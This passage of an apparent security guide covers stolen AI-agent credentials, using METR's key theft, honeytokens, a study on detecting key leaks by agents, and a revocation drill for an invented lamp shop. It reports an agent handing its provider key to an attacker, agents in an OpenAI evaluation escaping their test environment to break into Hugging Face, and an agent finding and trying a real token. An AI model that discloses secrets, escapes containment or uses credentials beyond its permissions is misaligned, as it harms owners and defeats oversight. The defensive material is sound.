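METR suspects that the attacker found the dashboard by searching public lists of new website certificates for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker asked an agent for the key to its model provider, and the agent revealed it. The attacker also added an SSH key to the server to get back in later. The stolen key was then used to consume about $600,000 worth of AI credits, which METR had received for free.

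METR gives several reasons for missing this. Its evaluations use models so heavily that staff were accustomed to high volumes and strange errors, including refusals for sending too many requests. Its usage dashboard didn't show the refused requests to all users. METR wasn't paying for the usage, so no bill or budget limited the spending. Keys of this kind also had no option to set a spending cap.

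The $600,000 averages about $28,600 a day over three weeks. METR doesn't publish its normal usage, so it isn't clear what alarm threshold would have caught the theft without also being triggered by a large evaluation. An alarm for unfamiliar network addresses might have caught the theft at any volume, but METR doesn't say where the requests came from.

Once staff realised that no evaluation explained the increase, they traced it to the server. They revoked all the researcher's access, stopped the server, copied its disk and replaced every credential on it. They also copied the researcher's laptop before wiping it. METR and its security consultants found no sign that the attacker had got any further. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, and the stolen key worked only for public models.

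METR has since tightened the rules on keeping its credentials on personal machines, and now reviews the security of any application a researcher wants to put online. It added spending alerts where providers allow them and began monitoring keys for unusual use. It also reduced the number of alerts that staff had learned to ignore.

### The query service that attackers touched

In early May, somebody warned METR that a group of hackers was targeting it. METR then saw the group probing its public systems, using agents for much of the search for weaknesses. While it investigated, METR switched off nearly all its public services and cut off its own staff's access to sensitive data.

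Around the same time, METR's website for publishing transcripts of AI tests had accidentally exposed a service for running read-only database queries. The service normally returned only public data, but a bug allowed access to unpublished results. The database also contained some sensitive models' data that should never have been there. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the service offline and paid a reward.

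The attackers had incidentally sent requests to this service, but METR found no indication that they discovered the bug or read anything non-public. METR considers it highly unlikely that they did, because they would have had to find the bug, identify the sensitive transcripts and download them without causing a single error message.

This is good evidence that the data stayed private, but it is weaker than a record of every query and its result. METR doesn't say how complete its records were, and has since increased its logging of database queries.

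METR had switched this service off during its first response, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. The attackers didn't try it again, but taking a system offline only helps in the long run if someone finds the flaw before turning it back on.

### Which alarms catch what

An owner can watch for several signs of misuse, and each one misses some attacks.

| Signal | What it catches best | What it misses | Likely false alarm at the lamp shop |
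|---|---|---|---|
| New network address | A copied key used from a thief's machine | A steered agent, or an intruder on the agent's server | The shop moves to a new server |
| New type of operation | A key used to export data or create accounts | Harmful use of everyday operations | A developer adds a feature |
| Volume | Bulk copying or a run of refunds | Slow theft | A bad batch of lamps |
| Spending | Stolen AI keys and payment fraud | Data theft | A busy week |
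| Honeytoken | Anyone who looks for keys and tries them | An attacker who uses only the agent's tools | An employee tries the fake key |

The address alarm is a good place to start, since the thieves in the Drift and ConnectWise cases both used unfamiliar addresses. The alarm for new operations should also cover requests that a service refuses. If a key that can only make refunds is used to attempt a payout, the refusal prevents the loss, but somebody has probably stolen the key.

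Lowering the threshold of a volume alarm catches more thefts but also causes more false alarms. Suppose the lamp shop averages 30 honest refunds a day, each independent of the others, and a swindler adds five fraudulent ones every day for 21 days.

| Alarm goes off above | Chance of at least one alarm with no fraud | Chance of at least one alarm with the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 40 refunds a day | 50% | 97% |
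| 50 refunds a day | 0.6% | 8% |

With the lower threshold, the alarm almost always catches the swindler, who would otherwise take $4,200 at $40 a refund. But it also goes off in half of all three-week periods without fraud, and each time an employee has to look through the day's refunds. If staff start to dismiss the alarm, as METR's staff had learned to do with errors, the shop loses most of the benefit.

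### Honeytokens

A honeytoken has no legitimate use, so almost any attempt to use one is worth taking seriously. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* recommends placing honeytokens, such as fake Amazon keys and fake MCP server entries, among the secrets and settings that attackers look for. The warning can come quickly; the thieves whom hrbrmstr watched tried the planted keys ten seconds after taking them.

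Once the lamp shop's broker holds the real keys, the agent's own server needs none. The shop can put a fake cloud key in the server's environment variables and a different fake key in the old configuration file that used to hold the deployment token. If an intruder tries either key, the alarm will show which of the two places they took it from. The alarm will also go off if the agent looks for a key and tries one of the fakes, as the agent at PocketOS did with a real token. It won't catch a swindler who talks the agent into a refund, because no one has to try a fake key.

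A 2026 breach showed why a clear alarm is useful. During an OpenAI evaluation, AI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems, because the agents' failed attempts hid the successful ones. Its automated security system also didn't rate the alert as urgent, so it didn't call the staff on duty. OpenAI later recommended honeytokens, partly because attackers who suspect a trap have to slow down.

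Cox, who works for the decoy vendor Tracebit, goes through the incident stage by stage to show where decoys could have raised an alarm. The reconstruction is plausible but untested, and Cox acknowledges the commercial interest. *Optional Traps* (2026), a study of how AI agents respond to decoy credentials, notes that few studies compare a system that has decoys with an equally well-protected one that doesn't. A honeytoken is cheap enough to be worth planting anyway, but an owner shouldn't relax other controls because of it.

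### Catching a key as the model gives it away

The alarms described so far go off after somebody uses a key. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, tried to detect the leak itself. In their threat model, an agent's input contains both credentials and text from an attacker who wants the agent to reveal them. The attacker can ask for a key directly, ask for it in code, or extract it a little at a time. The attacker may know that detectors exist but can't change them, and doesn't know which credentials are fake.

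The researchers built three detectors:

- The first reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it writes its answer. It measures how far they are from the values for harmless requests, and a small neural network decides whether the model is about to reveal a key.
- The second places realistic honeytokens in the model's input and scans the output for them.
- The third estimates how much secret information each reply gives away and adds this up over the conversation.

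The second detector's success depends on how many of the visible keys are fake. If there are *m* real keys and *k* fake ones, and the attacker takes one at random, the chance of detection is

*k*/(*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*)

where *β* is the chance that the scan misses a leaked fake. With two real keys, eight fakes and a *β* of 1%, that is 79%. If a broker keeps all the real keys out of the input, *m* is zero and the chance rises to 99%. But if a label or some other clue shows which key is real, the attacker can avoid the fakes.

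The third detector is for slow leaks. It counts at most log<sub>2</sub> 17, or about 4.1 bits, per reply. In the main test it blocked the conversation at 10 bits, so it needed at least three replies before it could block.

Chauhan and Revankar tested on small open models with up to 8 billion parameters and, without the first detector, on closed models. They took the attacks from four public benchmarks and measured false-alarm rates on 1,000 harmless requests.

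| Method | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | 60% | 15% |
| Filter on outgoing text | 55% | 8% |
| Honeytoken scan alone | 30% | 0% |
| Activation detector alone | 88% | 1.5% |
| Combined system without activations | 71% | 0.8% |
| Full combined system | 94% | 1.8% |

In a separate test on 50 artificial 20-turn conversations, the third detector caught 90% of slow leaks with no false blocks, while a honeytoken scan caught 6%. The detector missed conversations in which the attacker asked early and left before the total reached the limit. An attacker can also reset the total by starting a new conversation.

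Even the lowest false-alarm rates would burden the lamp shop. Suppose it checks each of its 500 daily tickets once, and one ticket in 1,000 is an attempt to steal a key. With a false-alarm rate of 1.8%, the full system would raise about nine false alarms a day and one real alarm every two days, so only about 5% of its alarms would be real. The shop probably couldn't use the full system anyway, because companies that sell access to a model rarely let customers read its activations.

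The tests also left out keys that an agent puts into a tool call, which Chauhan and Revankar call a severe blind spot. The lamp shop's agent answers customers through an email tool, so a key in one of its replies would be inside a tool call, which the detectors didn't check. The researchers suggest scanning each tool call before it goes out. The shop's broker could do this, since every request passes through it.

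### The order of response

When an alarm turns out to be real, the order of the next steps matters.

1. Stop the agent and anything that restarts it automatically, then save a copy of its disk as evidence. A stopped agent can't follow more instructions or read new keys.
2. Revoke its keys and refresh tokens, because a thief may have copies that work without the agent.
3. Look for keys, accounts and applications that the intruder created. If the old keys still worked during this search, the intruder could create another one after the staff had finished checking.
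4. Rotate every other secret that the agent could read, using the reach map to find them.
5. Check the agent's memory and stored instructions.
6. Restore the agent with narrower access.

If the alarm shows a key in use at an unfamiliar address, one person should revoke that key while another stops the agent.

An intruder who could read an agent's key where it was stored can also read its replacement, because the new key goes in the same place. Rotating the keys first lets the agent keep working, but it can leave the intruder with access. Staff may also stop looking because they believe they have dealt with the theft.

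Something like this may have happened to Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security, though no AI agent was involved. In late February 2026, attackers stole a privileged token from the project's automated workflows. The team disclosed the theft on 1 March and then replaced its credentials, but according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), it didn't revoke the old ones all at once. For a few days, the attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials.

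Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) confirms that the attackers kept some access through credentials that were still valid. On 19 March they published a malicious version of Trivy and redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a related tool to code that stole credentials. The team removed the malicious files that evening, but the attackers were back on 22 March. Aqua eventually locked down every automated action, service account and token in its open-source projects. Aqua's account does not establish whether the attackers stole new secrets or kept an old one that the team had missed. Revoking every credential before issuing replacements would have prevented either.

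Revocation can also take longer than the settings page suggests. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, deleted a Google API key in each of ten trials and kept sending requests with it. The keys worked for another 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. Google service account keys stopped working after about five seconds. Google first declined to fix the delay, then reopened the report in May as a top-priority bug. Leon advises allowing 30 minutes for a deletion and watching the key's use until then. Another researcher had found that deleted Amazon keys worked for four more seconds, which was long enough for an attacker to create new credentials.

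Some Drift customers had to revoke API keys one service at a time. Users of Hyperagent, a service for running AI agents, had to do the same after a security incident at Composio, which connected Hyperagent to other applications. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* states that neither company could cancel keys users had supplied themselves.

An attacker's instructions can stay in an agent's memory after the keys have changed, so the memory needs checking too. If the lamp shop's agent saves notes between tickets, a hostile email could make it save a note that a certain customer's refunds need no approval. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a review of research on agent security, recommends recording where each memory came from, so that the owner can isolate any that are suspicious or have no known source. Without such a record, it is safer to restore the memory from a copy made before the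 intrusion.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend introducing agents in phases and expanding their access over time. An owner can restart a compromised agent in the same way. The lamp shop's agent could spend its first week back only reading orders and drafting replies, while an employee pays the refunds.

### A drill at the lamp shop

None of the ten benchmarks that *Clawed and Dangerous* examined tested whether revocation works or how quickly it contains an attack. An owner therefore has to run a timed drill to find out how long it takes to cut off a compromised agent.

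Suppose a honeytoken on the invented shop's agent server raises an alarm at 10:00 on a Monday. The shop has already deleted the deployment token but hasn't yet moved its other keys into a broker. All the times are invented, and several people work on the revocations at once.

| Step | Who does it | Time needed | Finished at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent and copy its disk | Lead developer | 10 minutes | 10:10 |
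| Lock the agent's database account and end its open sessions | Lead developer | 5 minutes | 10:15 |
| Delete the payment key | Finance manager | 5 minutes | 10:15 |
| Withdraw the helpdesk grant | Head of support | 10 minutes | 10:20 |
| Remove the agent's app from the team chat | Nobody named | 3 hours | 13:10 |
| Look for new keys, accounts and applications | Lead developer | 1 hour | 14:10 |
| Rotate the other secrets that the agent could read | Lead developer | 40 minutes | 14:50 |
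| Check the agent's memory and instructions | Head of support | 30 minutes | 15:20 |
| Restart the agent with narrower access | Lead developer | 40 minutes | 16:00 |

The longest delay occurs because the team chat token has no named owner. Staff spend most of the three hours finding out who has permission to remove apps from the chat. Meanwhile, they don't issue any new keys, because an intruder who can post there could pose as a colleague and ask for one. With a named owner, this step would take ten minutes and the drill would end at 13:10 instead of 16:00.

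The chat token can only post in one channel, so the delay mostly wastes the shop's time. It would be much worse if the inventory listed no owner for the payment key. If the payment service enforced no cap, a thief issuing one $40 refund a second could pay out $432,000 in three hours. So the shop should fill the gaps in its inventory for the most dangerous keys first.

Naming an owner for the chat token would reveal a smaller delay. The helpdesk may keep accepting an access token until 11:20, an hour after the head of support withdraws the grant. The lead developer should check the helpdesk for new accounts last, or check it again after 11:20.

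With a broker in place, the lead developer could block all the agent's requests by changing one setting. The shop should also repeat the drill on a Sunday night, when the agent is working but the finance manager may not answer the phone.
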